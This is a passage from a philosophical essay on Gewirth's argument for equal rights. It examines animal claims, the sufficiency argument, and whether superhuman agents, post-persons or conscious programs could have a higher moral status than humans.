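Both courts treated the elephants' abilities as irrelevant, so better experiments would not have changed the outcome. This avoids the problem of measuring those abilities, but it leaves the ethical argument from marginal cases unanswered. An infant can benefit from habeas corpus without any of Happy's abilities. The fact that she is human explains why the law treats her differently from Happy, but not why it should.

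### Korsgaard: a good of one's own

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks that measuring animals against agents is the wrong approach. She starts from Kant, who thought that we have no duties to animals themselves and condemned cruelty to them because it makes people crueller to one another. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), she argues that Kant's own theory requires that we have duties to animals themselves.

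Like Gewirth, Korsgaard starts from what people commit themselves to when they act. A hungry woman who decides to eat treats her meal as worth having and expects other people to take her interest in it seriously. Kant thought she could expect this because she is a rational being who can make moral laws. Korsgaard agrees that only rational beings can make such laws and be bound by them. But the woman often asks others to respect things that are good for her as an animal, such as food or freedom from pain. If her animal good matters simply because it is good for her, then so does the good of every creature for whom things can go well or badly. *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Duties to Animals* (2014) similarly argues that Kantian ethics cannot protect human vulnerabilities unless it protects sentient animals too.

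On this view, the strength of the rabbit's claim does not depend on its abilities. Korsgaard also denies that humans are more important than other animals in any absolute sense, since whatever is important must be important to someone. The man and the rabbit each have a life that matters more to them than the other's does. Creatures still differ in what they need, and a rabbit has no use for a right to vote. But the man in the town may not treat the rabbit's life as worth a fraction of his own. Korsgaard thinks that people should not kill animals for food.

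Korsgaard's argument has a gap in the same place as Pluhar's. A prisoner who refuses food in protest values eating only as a means, so he can demand freedom and well-being without agreeing that his animal good matters for its own sake. Korsgaard can correctly reply that almost nobody values relief from his own pain only as a means, but Gewirth needs a premise that no agent can reject.

Korsgaard's view also makes the famine case harder to judge. Gewirth can say that the man may kill the rabbit because he is an agent and the rabbit is not. Korsgaard can explain why the man wants to live, but that explanation applies to the rabbit as well.

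## Why do more capable agents not have greater rights?

On Gewirth's view, the man in the famine may kill the rabbit because both stand to lose their lives and he has the larger share of the right to life. A far more capable agent could try to justify killing the man in the same way. On the invented scale, a dog scores 15 and an adult human 100. Suppose a superhuman agent scores 10,000. Gewirth's rule about units has no upper limit, so the man would have one per cent of that agent's rights, whereas the dog has 15 per cent of his.

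A rescue crew that weighed rights to life in this way would have to let ninety-nine people die in a fire to save one superhuman agent. Under the same rule, a woman who scored 130 would have 30 per cent more rights than a neighbour who scored 100. This is the "elitist conception" that Morris found in Gewirth's theory and Gewirth denied holding. So Gewirth needs a reason for rights to stop increasing at 100 even if no superhuman agent ever exists.

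### What more than a full right would be

A partial agent could have fewer rights than an adult, narrower rights, or rights with less weight. But it is hard to see how a superhuman agent could have more rights than an adult human, who already has all the generic rights.

An agent more capable than humans might have a slightly wider right to freedom. It could safely do things that would be reckless for a human, such as flying a helicopter between tower blocks, so other people would have less reason to stop it. But a trained pilot may already do things that her passengers may not, and nobody concludes that she has a stronger right to life than they do.

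To justify greater rights, the superhuman agent would therefore have to hold that when it and a human need the same thing equally badly, its claim counts for more because it is more able.

### Having purposes does not come in degrees

Gewirth's principle of proportionality applies only when a quality varies "in the respect that is relevant" to justifying a right. In his reply to Morris, he grounds the rights in having purposes that one wants to fulfil, which does not vary in degree. A superhuman agent that plans further ahead and knows far more than a human would therefore not have greater rights on this account.

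Beyleveld calls having purposes that one acts for an "invariant relational property". This relation between an agent and its purposes either holds or does not. An agent needs certain abilities to a certain degree for the relation to hold, but further ability does not make it hold any more. Suppose a superhuman agent wants to make Mars habitable and a retired man wants to finish a crossword. The superhuman agent has a grander purpose, and perhaps a better chance of success, but the man has also chosen his purpose and wants to achieve it. Similarly, people must reach a minimum age to vote, but they do not get more votes as they grow older.

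Pursuing a million projects at once would not give the superhuman agent a claim to greater rights, because the generic rights protect the conditions for pursuing purposes in general and do not guarantee that an agent will achieve each one. If the retired man takes up twenty hobbies, he doesn't need twenty times as much protection against assault.

In *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights*, Per Bauhn (2024) argues that Gewirth's concept of prudence implies that a prudent agent should claim rights to the goods that agents in general need rather than to the goods that its own projects need. If he is right, the superhuman agent's plans for Mars do not give it a generic right to rockets.

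All this assumes that agents have their rights because they have purposes. The superhuman agent might instead say that it has its rights because it is so intelligent.

### Would you lack the rights without it?

Gewirth uses the sufficiency argument to rule out the claim that more capable agents have greater rights. In a summary that Stuart Toddington quotes, he says that every agent must claim the generic rights "for the sufficient reason that he is a prospective agent". A sufficient reason needs nothing added to it. We can ask anyone who offers a narrower reason whether they would lack the rights if that reason did not apply to them.

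Suppose the superhuman agent answers that it would lose its rights if its intelligence fell to a human level. On this view, other agents could then interfere with its freedom and well-being as they liked. But it would still be an agent, and it would still need freedom and well-being to pursue whatever it then wanted. It claimed the rights because of this need, and no step of Gewirth's proof mentions intelligence. So it would be saying both that it has the rights simply as an agent and that it would not have them as an agent of ordinary intelligence.

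Suppose instead the more capable agent answers that it would keep the generic rights if it had only ordinary intelligence. Then its intelligence is not the reason it has them. It has also admitted that agents of ordinary intelligence, including humans, have these rights.

Beyleveld sets out the argument, which Gewirth gives in *Reason and Morality*, in more formal terms. D stands for any quality that some agents lack, such as great intelligence. In outline, the agent reasons as follows:

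1. I must think that I have the generic rights, provided only that I am an agent.
2. Suppose that being an agent is not enough, and that I have the rights only if I also have D.
3. Then, if I were an agent without D, I would not have the rights.
4. But according to step 1, I must think that I have them whether or not I have D.
5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so I must reject the supposition in step 2.

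The contradiction is between claiming the rights as an agent and requiring something more than agency, so it arises whether or not the superhuman agent could lose D. The agent cannot escape it by objecting that it could never be an agent of ordinary intelligence because anything with a score of 100 would be somebody else. Similarly, perhaps a woman born in 1990 could not have been born in 1890, but she can still see that her right against assault does not depend on her date of birth.

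Step 1 is the vulnerable part of the argument, since it already includes the phrase "provided only that I am an agent". Gewirth would defend it by pointing to how the agent arrived at its claim. In his reply to critics, he says that the ground on which the agent claims the rights "consists in his own agency". A superhuman agent and a burglar can both go through the proof without needing to mention how intelligent they are.

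### Equal rights, or just some rights?

*Reason and Morality: A Critique of Alan Gewirth's Argument for an Egalitarian Morality* (1980), a University of Notre Dame doctoral dissertation that shares part of its title with Gewirth's book, was an early challenge to his argument. John Joseph McCall almost certainly wrote it. The university's *Past Ph.D. Recipients* names him as the only person who received a doctorate that year for work on Gewirth, although it gives his dissertation a different title.

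McCall makes two main objections to Gewirth's extension of rights to all agents. First, he argues that it depends on a controversial view of reasons for action, and that on another view, a rational agent need not consider other people's interests at all. This would undermine the whole proof, not just its claim about equality. Second, he argues that even if agents must consider one another, Gewirth has not shown that agency is the only quality on which an agent can rationally base its claim to rights, so it may be rational to give rights to freedom and well-being only to agents who meet some stricter condition.

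The sufficiency argument is a fairly good answer to this second objection. If a group of agents claimed that only they had rights because only they were intelligent enough, each would have to admit that it would have no rights without that intelligence. McCall could still reject step 1, but he would then be denying that agents claim rights because they need freedom and well-being, which is an objection to an earlier part of the proof.

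The philosopher William O'Meara raised a more difficult problem. He argued that Gewirth had not shown that someone who claims superior rights because of superior intelligence necessarily contradicts himself. A superhuman agent could say that all agents have the generic rights because they are agents, and that its own rights have extra weight because it is more intelligent. Without its intelligence, it could add, it would keep the generic rights and lose only the extra weight. This position is consistent with step 1.

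The sufficiency argument, as it stands, shows that every agent has the generic rights, but not that every agent's rights have equal weight. A reason can be sufficient for having something without being the only thing that affects how much one has. For example, a library might lend books to everyone who lives in the town but let teachers go to the front of the queue. Living in the town is sufficient for being able to borrow, but teachers still have an advantage.

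### Extra weight at other agents' expense

Gewirth can close most of the gap by noting that the extra weight of the superhuman agent's rights makes no difference until they conflict with someone else's, and then the other agent loses something it would otherwise have kept. Similarly, if a teacher gets the only copy of a book sooner, someone else has to wait longer for it.

We can also ask whether the superhuman agent, if it were the less intelligent one, would accept that a more intelligent agent could take away its freedom or well-being for the sake of something no more important. If it would not, it rejects the rule that gives it extra weight. If it would, it accepts that it might have to do without the conditions of its own action for a reason unrelated to how much it needs them, even though it had judged that it must have them whatever its purposes.

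The superhuman agent can resist this, because equal rights also require agents to give things up. Klaus Steigleder (2026, in Düwell et al., eds.) gives the example of a starving person whose right to life may take precedence over the property of someone with plenty of food. The owner has to accept this loss, so his judgment that he must have freedom and well-being cannot mean that nobody may ever take anything from him. The superhuman agent might then ask why the owner can accept that a hungrier person's claim comes first but not that a cleverer agent's does.

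An agent already has a reason to give priority to the hungrier person. He claims rights to food and property because he needs them to act, and he can see that action depends more on food than on spare property. He therefore ranks the two goods for the same reason that he claims rights to them. But his claim does not commit him to thinking that food matters more for a more capable agent.

This is close to Beyleveld's reasoning. He holds that qualities agents do not necessarily share cannot give some of them "additional or stronger generic rights". As in his reply to Steigleder about potential agents, he asks only what an agent's own agency commits it to. Every agent must have some control over its behaviour, for example, but an agent need not be human or especially intelligent. A human can therefore say that superhuman intelligence carries no extra weight without denying that she is an agent.

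Beyleveld's argument proves that nobody has to grant the superhuman agent greater rights. But O'Meara's objection was about whether the superhuman agent contradicts itself by claiming them. I think it does if it accepts the PGC for Gewirth's reasons. In Gewirth's proof, the only reason to put one claim before another is how much action depends on the good in question. An agent that puts its own claims first because of its intelligence is using a different principle.

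But someone might accept that agents have generic rights and also hold, for reasons unrelated to Gewirth, that intelligence is a great good in itself and that the rights of intelligent beings therefore weigh more. O'Meara seems to be right that the sufficiency argument does not show that this person's view is contradictory. To show that, Gewirth has to establish that an agent who claims freedom and well-being claims a protection whose strength does not depend on the agent's abilities. I find that plausible, but it is an additional step. In *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality*, Beyleveld sorts the criticisms that Gewirth's argument had received by 1991 and devotes a chapter to the argument's final stage, where the sufficiency argument belongs. He blames much of the resistance to the argument on misunderstanding, but O'Meara's objection does not seem to rest on one.

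A superhuman agent would also have a practical reason to be careful about claiming extra weight. If it scored 10,000 and another agent later scored 1,000,000, it would have only one per cent of the newcomer's rights under its own rule. This might persuade an agent that expects to have more capable successors, but it would not persuade one that was sure of remaining the most capable.

### Can a human already have the highest value?

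Steigleder offers another way to rule out greater rights. He thinks that Gewirth's proof needs an argument like one of Kant's, because a moral norm can bind only agents who can set their own interests aside, and agents must have reason to think that they can. He argues that an agent who reflects on what she does must think that she sets her own ends for reasons she considers adequate, that she can criticise and correct these reasons, and that she can act against her own interests when the reasons require it. She must then regard herself as a possible source of what is good in itself, and so as having "absolute value or dignity".

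The agent also knows that she needs freedom and well-being and that other agents could damage them or leave them alone. Steigleder concludes that she must think other agents owe her these goods. Because those agents are also sources of ends, they have the same dignity and rights. This makes her claim a moral one from the start, so he thinks Gewirth no longer needs the separate step that extends an agent's rights to everyone else.

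Steigleder allows that value can come in degrees, so that an old tree might have some value in itself and a mammal might have more. But he also says that a being may have a value that nothing can surpass, and in the 1998 essay that Beyleveld quotes, he wrote that agency gives every agent an "unsurpassable status". If ordinary humans already have the highest possible value, a superhuman agent cannot have a higher one.

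Steigleder's treatment of rescue illustrates this equality. He imagines an elderly philosopher, whose best days are long gone, who sees a young person drowning who might one day win a Nobel Prize in medicine. Steigleder says that she does not have to risk her life, even if the young person could achieve more, because such a duty would give the young person a greater right to life than she has. She must help if she can do so without a comparable loss to herself, for example by throwing a rope. If a rescuer can safely save some people but not all of them, and none of them has a special claim on her, she must save as many as she can. On this rule, a crew that could save either one superhuman agent or two humans should save the humans.

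The weak point in Steigleder's argument is the step from absolute value to the highest value. The argument shows at most that an agent's value is unconditional, so that she would have it even if she were no use to anybody. But an unconditional value need not be the greatest possible, just as an unconditional promise of ten pounds is still a promise of only ten pounds.

The abilities Steigleder relies on also vary. A superhuman agent could examine its reasons far more thoroughly than any human can, and it might set ends that no human could think of. To conclude that all agents have equal dignity, Steigleder has to treat being a source of ends as all-or-nothing, just as Gewirth treats having purposes. Steigleder's account explains better than Gewirth's why an agent's value might matter when rights conflict, but it depends on the same assumption. He says that he has only roughly outlined this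 part of the argument and that it needs more work.

### Why should degrees stop counting at the threshold?

The superhuman agent also complains that humans seem to have stopped counting abilities at exactly the point that suits them. Gewirth says that a child with a score of 40 has only some of an agent's rights because it falls 60 points short of a human, yet a human falls 9,900 points short of the superhuman agent and loses no rights. Philosophers outside Gewirth's tradition have a similar problem when they say that people of unequal ability have equal moral status.

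A quantity can coherently matter only up to a limit. Paying £40 of a £100 debt settles two-fifths of it and paying £100 settles all of it, but paying more settles nothing further. Rights could follow the same pattern if they depended on how close a being is to agency, because a being that is already an agent cannot get any closer. Steigleder uses such a measure, which he calls "proximity to agency", although Beyleveld notes that Steigleder applies it mainly to what he calls rudimentary agents and does not count newborns among them.

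Gewirth still has to explain why being close to agency gives a being any rights at all. The sufficiency argument concerns only the reason that agents have for claiming rights. If that reason is simply being an agent, a three-year-old who is not an agent doesn't have it, however close she is. If the reason is having the abilities that agency requires, she has it to some degree, but a superhuman agent has it to a far greater degree than a human does. To give the child some rights without giving the superhuman agent greater rights than a human, Gewirth needs the abilities to count for their own sake below the threshold of agency and only as a means to agency above it.

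Gewirth could answer that a child's abilities matter because they make her purposes more fully her own, and that this process is complete when she becomes an agent. A toddler wants whatever catches her eye, whereas an adult can ask herself whether she should want it. But the process may never be complete. Someone who chooses a career at twenty has little idea what it will be like, and a superhuman agent might choose with much fuller knowledge. Gewirth would have to say that an agent needs to know only the relevant circumstances, and that further knowledge improves her choice without making it more her own. A burglar has to know that he is breaking into a house, but not how locks are made. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the threshold depend on a judgment about how much knowledge is enough.

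The four accounts below differ mainly about what happens below the threshold. The figures are percentages of an ordinary agent's rights, except that the entries for the dog and the child in the last row describe protection and not rights:

| Account | Dog (15) | Child (40) | Human (100) | Superhuman agent (10,000) | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapped line | 15 | 40 | 100 | 10,000 | Gewirth's rule about units, taken alone |
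| Capped ramp | 15 | 40 | 100 | 100 | The principle of proportionality up to 100 and the sufficiency argument above it |
| Single step | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | The sufficiency argument and the objection about waiving |
| Probability of agency | Some | More | 100 | 100 | Precaution about other minds |

The view that rights keep increasing with agency has the weakest support. It relies on Gewirth's sentence about units in the Principle of Proportionality and ignores the condition at the beginning of that principle, that the quality must vary in the respect that justifies the rights.

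Gewirth holds that the generic rights increase with abilities up to the threshold of full agency and are equal above it, so he has to explain why abilities count below the threshold but not above it. Beyleveld and Pattinson hold that every agent has these rights in full, and that abilities matter only because a being needs enough of them to be an agent. They have no such difference to explain, because this is equally true of a child and a superhuman agent.

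Beyleveld and Pattinson's appeal to uncertainty does not give more capable agents greater rights, because the probability that a being is an agent cannot be higher than 1. Even without their rule that ostensible agents count as certain agents, a human who was 99 per cent likely to be an agent would lose only about one per cent of her weight compared with a being that was certainly an agent. A superhuman agent would have to think it 99 per cent likely that she was not an agent to reduce her to one per cent of its weight.

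The equality of humans and superhuman agents does not depend on Gewirth's treatment of children and animals. He could give up partial rights for dogs and three-year-olds and still keep the cap, which would then be easier to defend. But anyone who thinks that abilities earn rights by themselves will have trouble explaining why rights stop increasing at 100. If the man in the famine says that he may eat the rabbit because he is cleverer than it is, he has no good answer when a superhuman agent gives the same reason for disregarding him. He avoids this problem if his reason is that he is an agent and the rabbit is not, because the superhuman agent could use that reason against him only by denying that he is an agent.

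## Could beings far above humans have a higher moral status?

Most people who have never heard of Gewirth's proof still believe that a clever woman's life counts for no more than her slower neighbour's. The best-known alternative explanation of why this is so comes from John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he based equality on the capacity to form a view of one's own good and to have a sense of justice. People have this capacity to different degrees, but Rawls thought it only matters whether they have it to some minimum degree. He called this a "range property" and compared it to being inside a circle, where a point near the centre is no more inside than a point near the edge.

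Gewirth argues similarly that all agents equally have purposes they want to fulfil. The circle analogy explains how people who differ could be equal in some respect, but not why that respect should matter rather than their differences.

### Looking inside the circle

Richard Arneson raised this problem in "What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?" (1999). If a capacity makes people matter, people with more of it would seem to matter more, and he doubted that any range property could justify equality. Such properties are also easy to invent. Everyone who earns at least £20,000 a year equally has the property of earning at least that much, but they are not all equally rich.

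Ian Carter tried to supply the missing reason in "Respect and the Basis of Equality" (2011). He argued that respecting people as agents includes treating them as opaque once they have reached the minimum, which means not prying into how good their abilities are. A polling official who tested each voter's judgment before handing over a ballot paper would demean the voters, even if he then gave everyone the same paper. Someone who doesn't look at abilities beyond the minimum can consider only whether people have reached it, and all who have are equal.

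The duty Carter describes would bind even a superhuman agent that saw every difference between people without having to look, because the duty does not depend on ignorance. Humans can often tell who reasons badly, and Carter asks them not to act on it. Similarly, an examiner who recognises a candidate's handwriting must still mark the script as if she did not. A superhuman agent could also disregard what it saw.

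A more serious problem is that Carter explains how to treat those who reach the minimum level of ability, but not where that minimum should be set. Adults assess children's abilities all the time, and they think this is compatible with respecting them because children have not yet reached the minimum. A superhuman agent might accept everything Carter says about respect, set a higher minimum that only beings like itself reach, and assess humans as humans assess children. It would need a reason to set the minimum there, and philosophers have been arguing for some years about whether there could be one.

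### A second threshold

The debate began with human enhancement, the use of drugs, genetic changes or implants to raise people's abilities, perhaps far beyond the present range. In 2009 Allen Buchanan doubted that this could produce "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than persons. On the view he prefers, a person is a being that can act on reasons, hold others to account and answer to them. How well she does these things does not affect her status, so enhancement would make her a more capable person, not a being with a higher status. He accepted that our failure to imagine a threshold above personhood does not prove that there is none, but he would remain unconvinced that there could be one until somebody described it.

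The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* uses "full moral status" for the highest degree of status, which includes a very stringent presumption against destroying a being or experimenting on it. Calling the status of persons "full" does not prove that no being could have a higher status.

Jeff McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, argues that a higher status is at least coherent, because persons are violable to a very low degree and other beings could be less violable still. Many people say that persons are inviolable, meaning that nobody may sacrifice them for the benefit of others, and it is hard to see how any being could have more protection than that. McMahan replies that few people believe this literally, since most would accept killing one innocent person if it were the only way to prevent the murder of a very large number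 of others.

McMahan illustrates this by supposing that we may kill one innocent person only to save about a thousand others from being murdered. He then considers beings whose mental capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. He finds it fairly plausible that we could kill one human to save only 900 of these beings, and that killing one of them might be justified only if it saved 1,100 or even 2,000 humans.

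The superior beings might all lie above a second threshold and be equal to one another, so he does not conclude that protection rises steadily with ability, a view he has never known anyone to hold. He also raises a problem for denying them a higher status. If they are our equals, and humans with the most severe cognitive limitations are also our equals, then those two groups are equal to each other, although the gap between them is more than twice the gap between us and the highest animals. This would be unsurprising if mental capacities had nothing to do with status, but then it is hard to say why animals have a lower status than we do.

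McMahan nevertheless suspects that Buchanan is right that having more of the same capacities would not give a being a higher status. People who put humans above animals generally think that humans have something animals lack, rather than more of something animals have. A higher status would then require a capacity that humans lack. Mihailov and Dragomir (2018), in *Will cognitive enhancement create post-persons?*, collect the candidates that philosophers have proposed. McMahan suggests a way of experiencing other people's mental states that would serve moral agents better than empathy, David DeGrazia suggests superior moral dispositions, and Thomas Douglas suggests the ability to take part in some new form of social cooperation.

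The traits McMahan and DeGrazia propose as grounds for higher moral status would make a being behave better, but it is unclear why they would make it matter more. A woman who felt a stranger's toothache as he felt it would have a stronger motive to call a dentist. But her own toothache would be no worse, and nobody would have a new reason to treat hers first.

Douglas's candidate is more promising, because people do treat the ability to cooperate as a reason to include or exclude others. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* points out that adults set up political institutions that some disabled adults cannot understand and in which children may not vote. By the same reasoning, beings capable of far more sophisticated cooperation might be entitled to replace human institutions with ones that no human could take part in. But a four-year-old who may not vote still has a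 right to life, and a surgeon may not take her organs to save several voters. So even if the parallel holds, it supports giving humans less say in such a society, but not treating their lives as worth less.

### DeGrazia's choice

DeGrazia thinks that anyone who ranks persons above animals will find it hard to deny that some beings could rank above persons. He imagines post-persons in the year 2145 who have learnt a dozen languages, rarely deceive themselves and almost never act against their better judgment. They see ordinary humans as haphazard moral agents. In his view, they would have about as much justification for ranking themselves above humans as humans have for ranking themselves above animals.

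Buchanan would answer that humans can be accountable and dogs cannot. DeGrazia replies that accountability is also a matter of degree. Owners expect a well-trained dog not to bite their friends, and parents expect a small child not to hit other children, although neither the dog nor the child is a full moral agent. If a dog's slight accountability does not make it the equal of humans, the modest accountability of humans might not make them the equals of post-persons.

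This reply confuses being accountable with being reliable. A man who constantly breaks his promises is unreliable, but his friends can still ask him why he did it, and he knows what they are complaining about. Their blame makes sense only because he is accountable. A dog's owner, by contrast, can train it or shut it in the kitchen, but she cannot ask it to justify itself. The post-persons of 2145 would have more to blame humans for than humans have to blame one another for, and so more reason to regard humans as accountable.

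DeGrazia is inclined to give up ranks of moral status altogether, including a higher rank for post-persons, in favour of what he calls the Interests Model. As Douglas (2012) explains in *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status*, the model gives all sentient beings the same moral status but allows that agents owe more to those with more or stronger interests. DeGrazia thinks we should normally save a man's life in preference to a dog's because the man loses more by dying, not because he has a higher status.

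On this model, a post-person would take priority over a human only when it had more at stake. The model also implies that a rabbit's pain matters as much as an equal pain in a human, and that people would have to stop most of what they now do to animals for their own benefit. DeGrazia accepts this. Those who do not accept it have to explain why the threshold of personhood matters in a way that no higher threshold could, which Gewirth attempts to do with his sufficiency argument.

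### Agar's argument from the known ranks

Nicholas Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, agrees with Buchanan that humans cannot describe a status above their own. He thinks we should expect one all the same. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A threshold need not be the last one. A language school puts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Small differences between students in the same class don't matter, but large ones would move a student up. All humans might similarly be in one class, with another above it.
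2. If a status depends on a mental ability, beings without the ability cannot properly understand what it is. Someone who really understands Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete could reproduce its main steps, and anyone who really understood a post-person's reasoning could do some of it and so would be a post-person. Our failure to describe a higher status is therefore what we should expect whether or not there is one.
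3. On such questions we should defer to sincere beings who reason better than we do. Agar finds it absurd that 0.999… is equal to 1, but he believes it because better mathematicians do.
4. Practical reasoning can improve without limit. Someone could in principle know English perfectly, but there will always be more mathematics to learn, and practical reasoning is more like mathematics.
5. We already know of three ranks. Rocks have zero status, sentient animals have some, and persons have more.
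6. So somewhere in the unlimited range above us, superior reasoners would probably recognise a fourth.

Agar compares his argument with the search for intelligent life on other planets. He thinks his argument is stronger because he can reason from three ranks of moral status, while astronomers have only one inhabited planet.

His opening steps are sound, but they establish only that a higher rank is possible and that humans might not recognise it. The argument that such a rank is probable therefore depends on counting the ranks we know.

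Mihailov and Dragomir object that rocks should not count as a rank of moral status, which leaves only two ranks. They argue that having zero status means having no status, just as someone without a job does not have a job that pays nothing. They also argue that induction goes from cases of one kind to more cases of the same kind, such as from life on this planet to life on others, whereas Agar infers a kind of status that nobody has observed.

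Stated this generally, their rule is too strict. Dmitri Mendeleev predicted chemical elements that nobody had observed, and he was right about several. But he had found a pattern among the known elements, with gaps where others should be. Mihailov and Dragomir allow this kind of inference. If an increase in some ability had already given one group of reasoning beings a higher moral status than another, we might expect a further increase to do the same.

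Agar has no pattern that extends from animals and persons to beings above persons, and this is the weakest point of his argument. On his account, animals have their status because they can feel, and persons have theirs because they can reason. A dog does not become a person by feeling more, so the difference between the two ranks does not show what would happen if a person reasoned better. The comparison with other planets fails for a related reason. Astronomers know a good deal about the conditions that made life possible on Earth and have grounds for thinking that other planets meet them, but nobody has a comparable theory of what produces a moral rank.

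Even where ranks form a series, counting them is a poor guide to whether there are higher ones. A country might let children work part-time at fourteen and vote at eighteen. That creates three ranks, but a visitor could not tell from their number whether citizens gain further rights at fifty. He would have to find out what the age limits were for.

Deferring to superior reasoners gives us a reason to accept their verdict once we have heard it, but no way to know beforehand what it will be. They would also be judging their own case. Agar requires them to be sincere, but slave owners often sincerely believed in their own superiority.

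Mihailov and Dragomir suggest that better reasoning might even have the opposite effect. Over the last two centuries people have extended rights to groups that had lacked them, and some now want to include chimpanzees. Superior reasoners might go further in the same direction. This idea is hopeful but not much better supported than Agar's, because a society can improve its treatment of those it considers lower in status and still think that some beings have a higher status than its own members.

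### Does protection depend on being at the top?

Agar also claims that it would be wrong to create post-persons. He assumes that they would behave perfectly and treat humans exactly as humans deserve, but he fears that humans would deserve less once post-persons existed.

Agar contrasts emergencies with opportunities. In an extreme emergency, most people would allow the sacrifice of a few, such as the workers at a nuclear power station, to save a town. Hardly anyone would allow researchers to kill people in experiments, even if the experiments led to a wonderful new drug. Agar considers two explanations of this ban. It may exist because people can reason, in which case it would stay in force whoever else came along. It may instead exist because people have the highest status of all the beings involved, in which case it would lapse as soon as post-persons needed the drug.

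Agar prefers the explanation based on being at the top. He says beings of higher status may generally use those of lower status, since we feed carrots to rabbits and test treatments on monkeys to benefit people. Post-persons descended from humans might find humans ideal for research into post-person diseases, just as humans use monkeys.

But the examples fit the other explanation equally well. Carrots and monkeys are not persons, so a ban that protects persons because they can reason would not cover them. No case has yet arisen in which the two explanations give different answers, since that would require a being with a higher status than a person. Agar's preferred explanation also has the odd consequence that a lethal experiment on a prisoner would be wrong if the drug were meant for humans but could be permissible if it were meant for post-persons, although nothing about the prisoner had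 changed.

Anyone who follows Gewirth has to choose the other explanation, because a person's need for freedom and well-being stays the same even if a more intelligent being exists.

Douglas suggested to Agar that a small difference in status might matter only in emergencies. Agar answers that the difference would probably be large, because the gaps between the known ranks are large. He is again drawing a conclusion about the next rank from two or three known ones, and the inference is no stronger here. Douglas has also argued that even if humans lost some protection, its distribution among all beings need not become worse. This might reassure an impartial observer, but it would be little comfort to the humans who lost protection.

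### Kagan's levels

In *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), Shelly Kagan ties moral status to mental capacities from the start, so he does not need an inference from known ranks. In his view, beings with richer and more complex minds have a higher status, and their interests count for more than equal interests of beings with a lower status. If a mouse and a woman have equally bad headaches, there is more reason to cure the woman's.

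The same rule applies above the human level. A being whose mind was as far beyond the woman's as hers is beyond the mouse's would have a higher status than her, and its headache would take priority over hers. This argument for a higher status is much more direct than Agar's, and anyone who ranks people above mice because of their mental capacities cannot easily reject it.

Kagan thinks that moral rules have to be usable by creatures with limited knowledge and abilities, so he favours a few broad levels of status over a separate figure for each individual. All ordinary people would then share one level, despite the differences between them. This is a sensible rule for humans, who could never agree on individual figures and would abuse them. But it depends on human limitations in a way that Carter's argument does not. An observer that could measure minds exactly, and could trust itself with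 the results, would have much less reason to use broad levels.

### More to gain, or more weight

In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider what humans might owe to conscious computer programs. They distinguish two ideas that are often confused in this debate. Some programs might be "super-beneficiaries", which gain much more well-being than a human from the same resources. Others might be "super-patients", whose interests count for more than a human's even when both have the same amount at stake.

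If a conscious program ran a thousand times as fast as a human brain, a day's electricity would give it nearly three years of experience. The same electricity might keep a patient's ventilator running for one day. Someone who gives equal weight to equal interests would have a strong reason to choose the program if only one could have the electricity. She would not have to think the program is a higher kind of being, just as a doctor who gives the last dose of a drug to the patient it will help most does not have to think that patient is a superior person. The program would be a super-patient only if its claim still came first when it and the patient would each gain a day.

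McMahan stipulates that his superior beings can have much more well-being than humans and live longer, so each loses more by dying. If each lost only 12 per cent more than a human does, 900 of their deaths would be a greater total loss than 1,000 human deaths. If each had twice as much to lose, it would be natural to require that 2,000 human lives be saved to justify killing one superior being. These numbers may therefore seem plausible even if the superior beings have no higher moral status. To test whether they have higher status, we would have to compare a human and a superior being who each had ten equally good years left. In that case, the intuition that the superior being should come first is much weaker.

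The more capable being does not always have more at stake either. A program with a dozen stored copies might lose very little if someone destroyed the computer it was running on, whereas a human has no copies. Some philosophers hold that moral status itself depends on vulnerability, and conclude that radically enhanced beings would have a lower status than ordinary humans.

Much recent writing on the moral status of AI concerns what AI systems may have at stake. In *The Moral Circle* (2025), Jeff Sebo argues against the assumption that humans will always matter most and take priority, partly because so many other beings might matter. Ten billion conscious programs could have more at stake than all of humanity, even if each counted for less than a person. That is a reason to take their interests seriously, but it does not give any single program a higher status than a single human.

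### Dignity without a rate of exchange

Some philosophers understand human dignity as a rank, which is a position relative to others. Jeremy Waldron describes it as a high rank, like nobility, that everyone now has. This is an attractive account of equality among humans, but it does little to protect them from being outranked by newcomers, since there could still be a rank above the one all humans share.

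Marie Göbel, writing in 2026 in the same collection as Steigleder, thinks that dignity must be more than a rank. Having moral status means mattering for one's own sake. She argues that we can make sense of this only by supposing that the being has some value in itself, and that a status as high as dignity requires an absolute value. Like Steigleder, she thinks that agents must ascribe this value to themselves and to one another, not that humans have some mysterious extra property.

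Göbel is writing about humans, but her account of "absolute" also bears on beings above them. Unlike something with a price, a human being has no equivalent that could replace it. One person's right may therefore give way only to someone else's weightier right, never to a calculation of numbers. This adds to the argument of Steigleder, who did not show that an unconditional value is also the highest possible one. If humans have no equivalent, nobody can work out how many of them a superhuman agent is worth, so it is not obvious how the agent's higher value could affect what happens to them. When a human's right conflicts with a superhuman agent's, the outcome depends on which right is weightier, not on which holder has the higher value.

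The extreme case with which McMahan began raises a difficulty. If we may kill one innocent person to save a thousand, there is a rate at which some lives may be sacrificed for others after all, at least in emergencies. Göbel can refuse to allow the killing whatever the number saved, but most people will find that too strict when the number is a million. Those who would allow it have to explain why the rate should be the same for every agent. Gewirth's proof gives them a reason, since the agents on both sides claim their rights on the same ground. Kagan, however, would base the rate on the capacities of those involved.

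## Could a superhuman agent use Gewirth's principle to discount human claims?

Kagan ranks beings by their mental capacities, so a superhuman agent that accepted his theory could use it directly to rank itself above humans. One that accepted the PGC would have to find a reason within Gewirth's theory to do so. András Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, argues that any artificial general intelligence must accept the PGC because it would have purposes and could reason. He makes this conditional on a formal proof that Gewirth's argument works, and Beyleveld admits that the argument has met with "widespread scepticism". Beyleveld and Pattinson remark that the principle concerns only vulnerable agents, those that others can deprive of freedom or well-being, and a superhuman agent might be beyond harm.

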